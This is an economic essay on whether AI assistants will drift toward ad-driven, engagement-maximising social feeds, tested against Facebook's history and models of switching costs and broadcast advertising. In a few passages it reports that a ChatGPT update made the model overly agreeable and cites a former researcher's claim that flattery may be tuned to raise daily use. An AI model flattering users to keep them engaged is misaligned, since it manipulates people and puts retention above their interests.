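# Whether the differences between AI assistants and social feeds will last

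## The claim that AI assistants will come to resemble social feeds

An AI assistant is a product that answers a user's requests in conversation. It uses a language model, a program that has learned to write text by training on large amounts of it. OpenAI reports in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) that its assistant, ChatGPT, reaches 1.2 billion people a week. ChatGPT's rivals include Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A social feed, like those on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, is a continuous list of posts or videos that software ranks by predicting what each user will respond to.

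People use AI assistants and social feeds differently, and different people pay for them. Some writers think these differences won't last. They compare today's assistants to Facebook in its early years, when the company was trying to attract users and advertising did not yet have its full influence, and they expect assistants to change as Facebook did.

### How each product works and earns money

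People see only some of the posts in their feeds, so the order of the posts largely determines what they see. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. Software sets the order by estimating how likely a user is to engage with each available post and putting the most likely at the top. Engagement here means measured use, and companies measure it differently. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Facebook uses a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments, while YouTube predicts how long a person will keep watching.

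Companies rank feeds by engagement because they can measure it after every post, through signals such as a like or a skipped video. A company may want ad revenue and contented users who return, but it can't use those goals directly to choose which of two posts to show. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by engagement*, argues that engagement is mainly a proxy for retention, the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month. In the experiments he surveys, people with engagement-ranked feeds were more active in the long run than people with chronological feeds (daily use was 1% to 9% higher) and spent at least 10% more time on the platform. He thinks companies choose retention when it conflicts with engagement. YouTube did so in 2012, when it switched from ranking by clicks to ranking by watch time. Clicks fell at first, and retention later rose.

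Engagement is a poor guide to what people say they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a study of Twitter, found that users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm picked for them.

Advertising gives companies a second reason to pursue engagement. Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reported revenue of $200.97 billion for 2025. About 98% of that, $196.2 billion, came from ads, according to PPC Land's *Meta's ad business hits record $58B as AI drives conversion gains* (2026). Meta showed 12% more ads than in 2024 and charged on average 9% more for each, which together account for the 22% growth in its ad revenue (1.12 × 1.09 ≈ 1.22). A company can show more ads by gaining users, by keeping each user longer, or by raising the ad load (the amount of advertising relative to other content). Keeping users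 longer costs Meta little because other users write the extra posts, mostly without pay. In its annual report for 2024, Meta listed "decreases in user engagement, including time spent on our products" among the things that could hurt its advertising revenue.

An assistant computes a new reply to each request, whereas a social feed ranks existing posts. Companies cover the computing cost of each reply, called its generation cost or inference cost, with subscriptions, sales to businesses, investors' money and, lately, ads. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. In AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*, OpenAI staff explained that a separate language model reads the conversation, assesses whether an ad would be of value to the user, and only then considers what the ad is worth to the advertiser. That model has no part in writing the answer.

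### Five claimed differences

People who doubt that assistants will turn into feeds can point to five differences.

- People bring assistants tasks. Someone who wants help with a résumé asks for it, gets it and can leave, and the request limits what the company can sensibly show. Recommendation software works under almost no such limit; the Knight First Amendment Institute essay draws the same contrast between feeds and search engines, where the search term ties the results down.
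- Each answer costs money to produce. A longer conversation means more computing, whereas the next post in a feed already exists.
- Some users pay. The premium versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude cost about $20 a month when the columnist Parmy Olson wrote about them in TechCentral in June 2025.
- Rivals are easy to try. The switching cost, meaning what a user loses in money, time, data or habit by moving, looks low when anyone can put the same question to another assistant. Feeds have a network effect: each person's likes and comments make the product more valuable to everyone else on it, and a person who leaves gives that up.
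- Advertising is light. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), a survey of official documents as of May 2026, found no paid ad product on record for the Gemini app, Grok, DeepSeek or Mistral's Le Chat. For ChatGPT, analysts at New Street Research put the share of chats that carry ads in 2026 at 20%, a modelled figure that appears in Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* (2026).

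Any of these differences could be structural or transitional. A structural difference comes from what the product does or costs, so it should outlast the market's growth phase. For example, an assistant must compute its answer after the user asks, while a post exists before anyone scrolls to it. The resulting gap in cost may shrink, but slower market growth won't remove it. A transitional difference comes from the market's stage and should fade as that stage passes. A generous free allowance funded by investors is transitional because it lasts only as long as they prefer growth to profit.

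### The transitional argument

Doctorow (2024), in *No One Is the Enshittifier of Their Own Story*, describes the general pattern, for which he coined the word "enshittification". Companies first treat their users well. Once users can no longer easily leave, the companies treat them worse to shift value to business customers, who pay the bills. Surplus capital from investors funds the early perks, according to the account of his later book in The New Republic's *How Much Worse Could the Internet Get?*. The argument that assistants will follow this pattern has three premises and a conclusion.

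1. Early social media had the traits that now set assistants apart. Critics can refute this one trait at a time. If Facebook never charged its users, for example, then its history cannot show what becomes of a product whose users do pay.
2. Social media lost those traits as its market matured. This fails if the traits survived, or if they went for some reason unconnected with maturity, such as a change in the law or in the devices people used.
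3. The forces responsible also act on assistant companies. To refute this, one would have to show that a force is missing or runs the other way. Suppose an extra hour of conversation costs more to generate than the ads in that hour bring in: the company then has no advertising motive to prolong it.
4. So assistants will lose the traits too. If assistants still had them years after growth had slowed and investors had stopped covering losses, the conclusion would be false.

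The conclusion does not follow from the premises as they stand, because a force acting on a company can lose to a stronger one. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models a company that decides query by query whether to put an ad in the answer. The ad earns money at once, while an answer without one may do more to keep the user and win a subscription. The best policy in the model is to show the ad only where its immediate payoff exceeds the long-term value of an ad-free answer. That means more ads when ad revenue rises or users mind ads less, and fewer when subscriptions become more valuable. The model is theoretical and does not establish what any company will do. It does show that defenders of the transitional argument need evidence that advertising outweighs subscriptions and the other things that hold it back, not only evidence that the pressure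 to advertise exists.

The phrase "resemble social feeds" is also ambiguous. It could mean that an assistant fills up with ads, or that its maker tunes it to hold people's attention for as long as possible. Evidence for one of these outcomes is not evidence for the other.

Google's search engine makes money from ads without long visits. Advertising typically brings in 80% to 90% of Google's revenue (Schneier on Security, *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, 2026), yet a person who searches for a plumber sees the ads within seconds and leaves. Ads can even shorten a visit. In a field experiment with 1,810 people, a browser extension hid 82% of the Facebook ads that some of them would have seen, and those people spent 6% more time on Facebook (Market Business News, *Hiding most Facebook ads increased users’ time on the platform*). The participants had all agreed to install an extension,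 so the size of the effect may not hold for everyone, but it suggests that a company that shows more ads loses some of its users' time.

Social feeds show more ads the longer people scroll, because the ads sit between the posts. The link between time and ad revenue looks weaker in ChatGPT. According to Digiday, OpenAI says most of its campaigns use pay-per-click pricing or bids aimed at a particular outcome, and an advertiser who pays by the click owes nothing if nobody clicks, however long the conversation. Longer conversations still create more opportunities to show ads, though. And some chatbots already combine ads with long use. Users of Chai, a romance and friendship app that shows pop-up ads, spent an average of 72 minutes a day on it in September 2024, according to Olson's column.

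### Who holds which view

The comparison between AI assistants and social media predates the ads in ChatGPT. In March 2024, Schneier on Security's *Let’s Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* discussed the similarities and warned that chatbots could draw personal data out of people by asking them mundane questions.

Olson argued most directly that the differences are temporary. In her column she granted that subscriptions were good for users because they gave companies a reason to build something useful, but she warned, "Don’t expect this status quo to last." She argued that subscription revenue has a limit and took Anthropic's new $200-a-month tier as a sign that companies were already running up against it. She considered advertising the most obvious other source of money and predicted that once it arrived, designers would find ways to prolong conversations, perhaps with more compliments,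 personal questions or emotional attachment. Ads did reach ChatGPT eight months later, but their arrival alone doesn't show that designers are prolonging conversations.

The January 2026 essay on Bruce Schneier's site, which he wrote with a data scientist, is less of a prediction. They argue that eighteen months earlier AI might plausibly have taken a different path from social media, because a few large firms did not yet dominate it and nobody had built it around selling attention. They note that since then Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's AI Mode and Amazon's Rufus had introduced or experimented with ads, and that OpenAI had announced on 16 January that it would test them too. They blame the companies' priorities, not the technology. This fits poorly with the strict form of the transitional argument, because if another path really was open, the market's maturing did not by itself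 close it. They also leave open whether OpenAI and Anthropic can sustain profitable businesses on subscriptions.

Zoë Hitzig spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, where her work included how the company priced its models. She resigned in February 2026, the week OpenAI began testing ads. Her New York Times essay, reprinted by DT Next, was titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit" (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads*, 2026). She does not think ads are wrong in themselves, since AI is expensive to run, and she expected OpenAI's first ads to follow the company's stated rules. She worried about later ads because OpenAI was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules." She cites Facebook as a precedent, since it promised users control of their data and votes on policy, but those commitments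 gradually eroded under an advertising model that rewarded engagement.

Hitzig also thinks the erosion may have begun. She cites reports that OpenAI already optimises for daily active users, and says it "likely" does this by making the model more flattering. She offers no figures. If the reports are right, they weaken the simplest version of her diagnosis, because the tuning would have started before OpenAI had any ad revenue to protect. That same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to a Super Bowl commercial by Anthropic by defending the ads as a way to offer AI to people who cannot afford a subscription.

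William J. Brady, who teaches management at Northwestern University, goes further than any of them. He argues in a newspaper op-ed that scepticism is more justified for chatbots than it was for social media, because chatbots speak in the first person, adapt to people's reactions as they talk, and are trusted in a way that no Facebook feed was. His argument does not rely on any premise about early social media, and it would hold even if all five differences lasted.

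OpenAI, however, said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for." It added that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. The reason it gave was commercial: people whom ChatGPT helps will subscribe for the long term. That reason depends on subscriptions, and OpenAI was describing its own aims six months before it began testing ads. After the ads arrived, Asad Awan, who leads product and engineering for them, told AdExchanger that OpenAI was not using them to keep people on ChatGPT longer.

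But OpenAI also wrote in the August statement that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because a return shows that ChatGPT was useful enough to come back to. Feed companies track this too, and according to Cunningham it is what they want most, so both kinds of product aim for retention. They may differ in how they get people to come back. OpenAI acknowledged in the same statement that an update earlier in 2025 had made the model too agreeable, and said that it had withdrawn the update and begun work on measuring long-term usefulness as well as whether users liked an answer in the moment. A count of returning users does not distinguish people who return because the assistant solved a problem from those who return because it was pleasant to talk to.

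## Establishing what early social media was like

The transitional argument begins with the claims that early social media had the traits that now set assistants apart and that it lost them as its market matured. Facebook is the natural test because it is the company most people who make the comparison have in mind, and its record is unusually open. It published detailed accounts before selling shares to the public in 2012, and an antitrust trial in 2025 revealed years of its emails and internal experiments.

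Facebook launched at Harvard in 2004 as "a threadbare tool to add friends and see their posts", according to Judge James Boasberg's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. It opened to the general public in 2006. By the end of 2011, almost 850 million people used it each month, and more than 3 billion do now.

### Who paid for early Facebook

Investors initially covered part of Facebook's costs. The company's prospectus, *Amendment No. 4 to Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2012), reports operating losses of $124 million on revenue of $153 million in 2007 and $55 million on revenue of $272 million in 2008. In 2009 Facebook made an operating profit of $262 million.

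Running the site did not cause these losses, which makes them different from the subsidy that users of assistants enjoy today. Cost of revenue, which covers data centres, bandwidth and the staff who operate them, was 27% of revenue in 2007 and 46% in 2008. Facebook lost money because it also spent heavily on engineers, sales and overheads, including $73 million of pay in shares in 2007. The sums were also small, with Facebook's cash from operations falling $143 million short of its spending on equipment over the two years combined.

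The table covers the three full years before the share sale. The user counts come from the prospectus, as reported by MarketingCharts, and the advertising shares come from infoDOCKET's *A Selection of Fast Facts and Stats Found in the Facebook IPO* (2012). Facebook calculated revenue per user by dividing each year's revenue by the average of its monthly users at the start and end of that year. For the two cost columns, Facebook's reported costs are divided by the same average.

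| Year | Monthly users at year end | Revenue | Advertising's share | Revenue per user | Cost of revenue per user | All operating costs per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 360 million | $777 million | 98% | $3.08 | $0.88 | $2.04 |
| 2010 | 608 million | $1,974 million | 95% | $4.08 | $1.02 | $1.95 |
| 2011 | 845 million | $3,711 million | 85% | $5.11 | $1.18 | $2.69 |

By 2009, the average Facebook user brought in about three and a half times what it cost to serve them, and by 2011 more than four times. These averages don't show how much an extra hour of scrolling cost, and Facebook warned investors that more engagement generally meant more spending on equipment. But nothing in these accounts suggests that Facebook had reason to want its users to leave sooner.

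Advertising supplied almost all the revenue in 2009, and it was hardly new then. Facebook had sold small ads to campus advertisers in its first year, and in 2006 it had agreed to let Microsoft sell banner ads on the site. (Judge Boasberg's opinion puts Facebook's ad revenue for 2009 at $80 million, citing an expert's chart. The accounts put it at $764 million, as ClickZ's *Facebook IPO Reveals $3.1B in Ad Sales Last Year* reports, and they are the better authority.)

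Advertising's share of revenue then fell to 85% because Facebook was earning more from games. It took a cut of up to 30% when people bought virtual goods in games such as Zynga's, and its income from payments and other fees rose from $13 million in 2009 to $557 million in 2011, according to ClickZ. Facebook itself was free to use. By 2025 advertising was back to about 98% of the company's revenue, the same share as in 2009.

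### How ads reached the feed

Between 2009 and 2011, Facebook's ad revenue roughly quadrupled. Most of the increase came from having more users. The average number of users nearly tripled, while ad revenue per user rose about 43%, from $3.03 to $4.34.

The number of ads that each person saw on early Facebook did not rise steadily. Late in 2010 Facebook "significantly increased the number of ads on many Facebook pages". Digiday's *5 Most Interesting Advertising Parts of Facebook’s IPO Filing* reports that Facebook showed 42% more ads in 2011 than in 2010 and that its ad prices rose 18%. But it had about 50% more users on average in 2011, so ads per user probably fell a little. At the end of that year it raised the minimum price in its ad auction to keep out low-quality ads, which reduced the number shown and left revenue about the same.

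Facebook showed no ads to people using it on their phones until March 2012, when it began putting "sponsored stories" into the mobile News Feed, its main list of posts. These ads were built around what a user's friends had done. By then, 488 million of Facebook's 901 million monthly users were on phones at least some of the time, and 83 million used it only on phones. The mobile feed's ad load tripled between 2014 and 2022, according to trial evidence that the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cites.

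Facebook's executives planned to attract users first and make money from them later. In talking points for investors, later an exhibit at the trial, the company admitted that it was not yet making meaningful money from phones and explained that its strategy had always been to build the best experience for users first, which would lead to "downstream monetization opportunities". This is close to an admission of what the transitional argument alleges, though the motive is milder than the one Doctorow describes, because Facebook was waiting for people to like the product and did not mention trapping them.

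The company has since repeated this sequence several times. Stories, which are posts that vanish after a day, started with almost no ads, and Facebook then added more. Reels, its short videos, arrived on Instagram in 2020 and on Facebook in 2021 with a lower ad load than the main feed. TikTok estimated internally that the shift to Reels would cost the company, by then renamed Meta, 6% of its ad revenue in 2022. Meta has since begun to raise the ad load on Reels. Its new Friends tab, which shows only friends' posts, had no ads when executives testified in 2025. John Hegeman, Meta's chief revenue officer, told the court that new parts of the app often start with few ads while the company works out how to add them without disrupting people.

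Meta was a mature and very profitable company when it launched Reels, but it still held back the ads. Light advertising therefore seems to depend more on the age of the product than on the age of the market. This gives us less reason to expect ChatGPT's light ad load to last on its own, and it makes the market's growth phase a poor guide to when ads will increase.

### What Facebook said about engagement

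Facebook was already trying to increase engagement when it filed its 2012 prospectus. One strategy it listed was to build "great social products to increase engagement", and it told investors that more engagement could mean more chances to show ads. It reported that the share of monthly users who came back on a given day rose from 55% in March 2011 to 58% a year later. It expected user growth to slow as more of its potential users joined, which would make its business "increasingly dependent on our ability to increase levels of user engagement".

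Facebook's January 2018 change to its News Feed appears to contradict that forecast. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that the feed would show more posts that got friends and family talking and fewer videos and articles from businesses and publishers. He said this would be better for people's well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on Facebook. Later that month, the company reported that changes it had already made, including showing fewer viral videos, had cut time on the site by roughly 50 million hours a day.

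Internal documents give a less flattering account. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied thousands of pages of them, and the Wall Street Journal drew on them in September 2021 in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*. Comments, likes and reshares had been declining through 2017, and staff saw the new ranking partly as a way to reverse this. The formula gave far more weight to comments and reshares than to likes. Company researchers then warned that it rewarded outrage.

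Facebook's talk of well-being may still have been sincere. The company could prefer conversation to passive viewing and also fear for its business if people stopped talking to each other. But the documents show that Facebook did not give up engagement in 2018. It accepted somewhat less time on the site in exchange for more interactions, much as YouTube had earlier accepted fewer clicks in exchange for more watch time.

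In emails from the following month, quoted by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, a Facebook employee described ads as a "tax" on engagement, and Zuckerberg wrote that replacing ordinary posts in the feed with ads would hurt engagement. The usual story leaves out this conflict between ads and engagement.

All this fits the forecast in the prospectus quite well. As growth slowed, Facebook paid closer attention to how each existing user behaved, though it had already been measuring and encouraging engagement before it went public.

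### Whether Myspace was lightly monetized too

Light advertising was not a feature of early social media in general, because Myspace, the other large network of the time, did not have it. News Corporation bought Myspace's parent company in 2005, when Myspace was far larger than Facebook. In 2006, Google agreed to pay at least $900 million over about three and a half years for the right to supply Myspace's search and text ads, provided that traffic held up. The guaranteed minimum was around $257 million a year, more than Facebook's entire revenue in 2007 and nearly as much as its revenue in 2008. Chris DeWolfe, a Myspace founder, later told Bloomberg Businessweek that the site had roughly doubled its ads because of the deal.

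So the first premise is false of early social media as a whole, at least for ads. Facebook carried few ads while its biggest rival, in the same market and at the same stage of growth, carried many. The difference looks like one company's choice, or its luck in having patient investors and no contract with Google to fulfil. Having few ads may have helped Facebook win.

It is hard to say how much this helped. Myspace also suffered from spam, slow pages and an impatient owner, and Facebook's tests, described below, found that ads reduce use less than one might expect. But Facebook had evidently noticed what happened to Myspace. In 2012 it warned investors that other social networks had lost their users, "in some cases precipitously", and it listed failing to balance ads against users' experience among the things that could make it lose users too.

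People remember early social media as light on ads partly because they remember the company that survived, and this can mislead comparisons with AI assistants.

### Srinivasan's argument about privacy

In exchange for using social media, people may give up privacy as well as see ads. Dina Srinivasan, a former advertising executive, argued in *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (2019) that Facebook competed by offering privacy for as long as it had to, then withdrew it.

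In Srinivasan's account, Facebook entered a crowded market and stood out by being closed. A new user needed a college email address, and an early privacy policy promised that Facebook would not use cookies to collect private information. Competition restrained it for a while. In 2007 it launched Beacon, which told people's friends what they had bought on other websites, but it backed down after users objected loudly. When users objected to new terms in 2009, it offered them votes on its policies. By 2014, Myspace had shrunk greatly and Google was closing its network Orkut. With these rivals weakened, Facebook announced that year that it would target ads using people's browsing on other sites, which it could follow through the Like buttons there. Because Facebook charged no money, Srinivasan treats this tracking as its price, which a company with new market power would raise by taking more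 data.

This argument is better than the general complaint that platforms get worse because it is specific about what users lost and when. Its proposed cause, that Facebook held back while users had somewhere else to go, is also testable.

The most serious reply to her argument is that her dates are right but her explanation is wrong. By 2014, many companies that nobody would call monopolists, including news sites and small advertising networks, were tracking people around the web. They did so despite heavy competition, because advertisers paid more for it. If competition did not stop a newspaper from tracking its readers, something else may have stopped Facebook in 2007. A defender of Facebook can add that users got something in return. Judge Boasberg reasoned this way when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition regulator, argued that a rising ad load amounted to a price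 increase. He said that one cannot call a product worse because of a single feature if the rest of it has improved.

Srinivasan still has a point that the reply does not answer. Users could object to Beacon because they saw it announce their purchases to their friends. Tracking through a Like button was almost invisible, so the absence of a revolt tells us little about whether people minded. I do not think one company's history can settle the matter, because Facebook lost its rivals in the same few years that tracking technology spread, and either could explain the change. The history does support the weaker claim that Facebook's restraint lasted about as long as it helped to win users, which is the claim that matters most for assistants.

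### The ruling in FTC v. Meta

The FTC sued Facebook in 2020, claiming that the company had held a monopoly in "personal social networking" since 2011 and had protected it by buying Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. Judge Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025.

The judge's opinion describes a product that has changed greatly. Americans now spend 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at content from friends. Short videos by strangers take up most of the rest. The judge gives six reasons for the change: the spread of smartphones, faster and cheaper mobile data, better recommendation software, friend lists that had gone stale, the arrival of TikTok, and a growing reluctance to post in public. He does not list advertising, and Meta gave up ad revenue, at least for a time, by moving people to Reels.

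He also found little sign that Meta had pushed friends' posts out against users' wishes. Facebook once raised the amount of friends' content by 20% in some people's feeds and cut it by 20% in others', and the time they spent hardly changed. When Instagram withheld Reels from a control group, the users who had Reels spent almost 50% more time on the app. The judge concluded that Meta was giving customers what they wanted. The experiments don't fully support that conclusion, because they measured time, and what people spend time on can differ from what they would choose on reflection. The Twitter study described earlier found such a difference for political posts.

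The evidence suggests that ads modestly reduced the time people spent on Facebook. A small group of users who saw no ads spent 7% more time there, close to the 6% in the browser-extension experiment. Meta estimated that cutting teenagers' ad load by 80% would make them use Facebook only 3% more often. This helps explain how the company could triple the mobile ad load without driving its users away. The judge also reasoned that the ads must have improved, since Meta would otherwise have imposed the higher load years earlier. In *Are LLMs the Best That They Will Ever Be?*, Rock finds the evidence more mixed and objects that the judge assumed consumers were rational. The objection has some merit, though the judge also had data showing that people increasingly bought what the ads offered.

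Meta won the FTC's monopoly case because the judge included TikTok and YouTube in its market. John List, an economist working for Meta, tracked the phones of 6,000 people and paid some of them $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. They moved a disproportionate amount of that time to TikTok and YouTube. After India banned TikTok in 2020, time on Facebook there rose by more than 60% within nine months, while a statistical estimate for India without the ban showed no change. Much of this evidence came from Meta's side, but the FTC offered no measurements of its own. With TikTok and YouTube in the market, Meta's share of the time people spend is about 30%. Without YouTube it is 54%, still below what courts usually require for a monopoly.

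The judge decided only whether Meta has a monopoly now, because the law the FTC sued under covers only current or imminent violations. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's summary notes that the ruling therefore stands regardless of how much power Meta had when it bought Instagram and WhatsApp. The judge acknowledged that apps for keeping up with friends "may have been a market unto themselves" in those years. The FTC said afterwards that it was considering its options, according to Tech Policy Press' *Key Excerpts Meta Wins Bout with FTC Over Instagram WhatsApp Deals*.

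The claim that social media consolidated can therefore still be true of roughly 2012 to 2018, but the consolidation did not last, since TikTok entered the United States in 2018 and took a large share of people's time. Facebook responded by copying TikTok rather than going back to friends' posts and fewer distractions. Competition for attention made Facebook more like a feed, which weakens the case that competition alone will keep assistants useful.

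### A verdict on each trait

Early Facebook use was task-driven only in a loose sense. People came to see what their friends were doing, and a visit had a natural end because friends posted only so much. Videos from strangers later removed that limit. But people who opened Facebook in 2008 weren't making a particular request, so the loss of that limit is little evidence of what will happen to a product that starts from one, such as an AI assistant.

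**Costly answers.** The first premise fails because Facebook spent less than half of its revenue on serving users, even in the years when it lost money, and more use generally gave it more chances to sell ads.

Early social media also lacked payment by users, and this case is clearer because Facebook and Instagram never charged for ordinary use. When European rules led Meta to sell versions without ads, fewer than 0.01% of users took the offer. That shows how few people will pay to remove ads from something they already get free, but not how many would pay for a more capable assistant.

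**Easy switching.** The second premise is at best half true for this trait. Early social networks competed hard, and Myspace lost its users to Facebook despite its size. Competition then probably weakened for some years before returning.

Light advertising is the transitional argument's best case, but the evidence comes from Facebook, not from early social media generally. Facebook had few ads for its size, kept them off phones until 2012, and later tripled the ad load in its mobile feed. It depended on advertising throughout, so it never had to choose between advertisers and paying users.

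## Choosing tests for whether a difference will last

Facebook's history leaves most of the five differences undecided, so judging them takes tests that do not lean on one company's past.

### Three tests

The first test is whether the difference comes from the product itself or from the stage of the market. One way to decide is to imagine the same product five years after growth has stopped, with owners who want dividends. A discount for new subscribers would probably be gone, because few new subscribers would be left to win. An assistant would still need a request before it could answer. Some causes fit neither description. Reels, for example, had a light ad load because it was new, even though it belonged to a mature company.

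Another test is whether a similar feature has survived maturity in another market. The precedent is relevant only if the feature has the same cause in both markets. A newspaper and an assistant may both carry few ads, but if the newspaper does so because readers pay for it, its history is relevant to the assistant's paying users and hardly at all to the rest. The test also needs a definition of maturity, such as several years in which growth was slow and investors no longer covered losses. A single surviving example disproves the claim that such features always disappear, but it can't show how often they last.

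The final test is whether the company would gain by dropping the feature, and whether users could leave if it did. If the company would not gain, the feature is safe even if users cannot leave. If it would gain and users cannot leave, the feature will probably go. If it would gain but users could leave, the outcome is harder to predict, because it depends on whether users notice the change and whether rivals are making it too.

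Applying the tests in this order saves effort. Thinking about how the product works is often enough to settle the cause of a difference, and looking up another industry's record is often enough to settle whether there is a precedent. A company's gain from a change is harder to judge because it depends on figures that the company seldom publishes. Two models from economics help with this last test.

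### Why early generosity is weak evidence

Economists study switching costs because they give a company power over its existing customers. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) sets out the simplest version. Two companies offer the same service for two periods, and neither can commit in advance to a price for the second. Suppose serving a user costs either company 5 per period, and a user who switches after the first period loses time, data and habits worth 4.

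In the second period, the rival cannot charge less than 5 without making a loss, so switching would cost the user 5 plus the 4 lost by moving, or 9 in total. The user's current company can therefore charge just under 9 and keep the user, for a profit of 4. Both companies expect that profit in the first period, so each will give up as much as 4 to win the user. Competition pushes the first-period price down to 5 − 4 = 1, and the locked-in user then pays 5 + 4 = 9 in the second.

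In this simplest case, the user pays 10 over the two periods, the same as with no switching cost, when the price would be 5 each time. The higher later price doesn't cheat users, even if they don't foresee it, because the companies do foresee it and compete by lowering the first price.

The compensation is often incomplete, however. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, reports that switching costs raise companies' profits in most theoretical models, although he concedes there is little convincing evidence from real markets and only a little from laboratories. One obstacle, particularly for free products, is that companies rarely pay people to use a service. If the switching cost in the example were 7, the first price would have to be −2 for the compensation to be complete. If companies stop at zero, the user pays 0 and then 12, which is 2 more than the service costs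 to provide. Companies may compete for that 2 by spending it on marketing, which doesn't benefit the user.

"Price" here can include quality, since Farrell and Klemperer point out that a company can exploit locked-in customers with low quality just as well as with high prices. For an assistant, the price of 1 might be a generous free allowance, the strongest model and no ads. The price of 9 might be ads in many answers, tighter limits, or a cheaper model under the same name. Users would find these changes harder to notice or rule out by contract than a higher bill.

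A company has good reason to treat its users well now whether or not it intends to exploit them later, so good treatment is weak evidence of its intentions. In the example, the first price is low because the second will be high. But generous companies aren't necessarily planning to exploit people; they may have patient investors or expect their costs to fall. We could distinguish the two kinds of company by the size of the switching cost and by how they treat users who are already committed.

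The two prices are clearest when a company can tell old customers from new ones. A company that must charge everyone the same has to compromise between exploiting the users it has and attracting more. In a model by Klemperer and Alan Beggs, this single price is lower when the market is growing faster, because new users then matter more. This is the best theoretical support for the transitional argument, since it links slower growth directly to worse terms. Slower growth also protects established companies, because a newcomer in a growing market can sign up people who have not yet chosen a product, whereas in a stagnant one it has to persuade people to take on the trouble of switching.

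In the same model, though, large market shares tend to shrink. The company with the most locked-in users has the most to gain from charging them high prices, which leaves room for smaller rivals to undercut it. Farrell and Klemperer call this the "fat cat" effect and add that economies of scale or strong network effects can overturn it.

Switching costs can exist even where leaving looks easy. Farrell and Klemperer cite an analysis of household purchases of breakfast cereal, in which changing brand carried an average implied cost of $3.43, more than the price of any of the brands. The method assumes that shoppers think only about the present purchase, so the exact figure is somewhat doubtful. But shoppers who change cereal lose no data and have nothing to learn, and they still appear to face a switching cost, so an easy sign-up page doesn't show that users will move.

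### What happens to ads when competition weakens

The switching-cost model treats ads as one more kind of price. *Market Provision of Broadcasting* (Anderson and Coate, 2005) models ads directly, for television and radio. In its model, two channels show different kinds of programme. Viewers watch for free, prefer one kind to the other in varying degrees, and dislike every ad. Each channel chooses how many ads to run, weighing the extra money per viewer against the viewers it would lose to the other channel.

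If both channels keep all the viewers between them, channel A's share of the audience is

½ + (γ / 2τ) × (B's ads − A's ads)

where γ is the annoyance of one ad and τ measures how different the programmes are. Specifically, τ is what the keenest fan of one channel would lose by watching the other. In equilibrium, each channel adds ads until the extra revenue from the viewers who stay just equals the revenue lost with those who leave.

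As an invented example, let γ be 2 and τ be 5, so that a channel that runs one more ad than its rival loses a fifth of the whole audience. Suppose also that advertisers pay less per ad as a channel sells more of them, so that *a* ads bring in *a* × (12 − *a*) per viewer. Two ads then bring in 20, three bring in 27, and six bring in the maximum, 36. The channels settle on two ads each. A channel that ran three would earn more per viewer, but its share would fall from 50% to 30%, and its revenue averaged over the whole audience would drop from 10 to 8.1.

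| Competition for viewers | Ads per programme | Ad revenue per viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Two rivals with similar programmes (τ = 5) | 2 | 20 |
| Two rivals with less similar programmes (τ = 16) | 4 | 32 |
| One owner of both channels | 6 | 36 |

When the channels have separate owners, the number of ads falls towards zero as the programmes become perfect substitutes. With a single owner it rises, because a viewer who leaves one channel lands on the other. Anderson and Coate quote two radio analysts on how station owners justified running more commercials after a wave of mergers: "We own the other station they're most likely to change to." The owner can still lose people who turn off altogether, though the table's figure of six ads is based on the assumption that nobody does. Because viewers can turn off, a market with one channel may carry fewer ads than a market with two if its viewers would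 rather do something else than put up with ads.

For users who pay, the model predicts that weaker competition raises the subscription fee, not the number of ads. A channel that can charge a subscription does better to remove an ad and raise the fee whenever viewers would pay more to avoid the ad than it earns, however many rivals the channel has. If this carries over to assistants, weaker competition would mean more ads for free users and higher prices for subscribers.

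### Assumptions that assistants may break

Both models assume that a person uses one supplier at a time. Someone who uses two assistants already knows how to use the second, so leaving the first is easier than the switching-cost model assumes. But using two suppliers can also lead to more ads, as Anderson and Coate find in an extension of their model. When viewers divide their time between channels, advertisers can reach the same people through either one. Each channel then has less reason to limit its ads to keep their price up, so it runs more of them. Viewers in the extension switch channels because their tastes change between morning and afternoon, so the result applies better to a person who uses one assistant for code and another for recipes than to one who leaves an assistant because of its ads.

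In the broadcasting model, a programme costs the same however many people watch, whereas an assistant costs more to run with every answer. If we add a cost per viewer equal to half of what the two ads bring in to the invented example, the equilibrium rises from two ads to nearly three, because the broadcaster loses less profit when a viewer leaves. The cost of generating answers may therefore discourage a company from prolonging conversations but encourage it to put more ads in them.

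Anderson and Coate also assume that viewers know how many ads each channel carries and get no benefit from them. An assistant's users may not notice a gradual increase in ads, which would weaken competition's restraint on them. But a person who has asked which dishwasher to buy may welcome a relevant ad, and a welcome ad wouldn't make them leave.

The switching-cost example holds the product and its cost fixed, and ends after two periods. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a rival with a much better model can win over users who wouldn't switch for a small discount. A company also expects to be in business after the second period, so it has reason to protect its reputation among people who haven't chosen an assistant yet. It can give up some of its power, for instance by selling a year's service at a fixed price, though that doesn't guarantee the quality of the answers.

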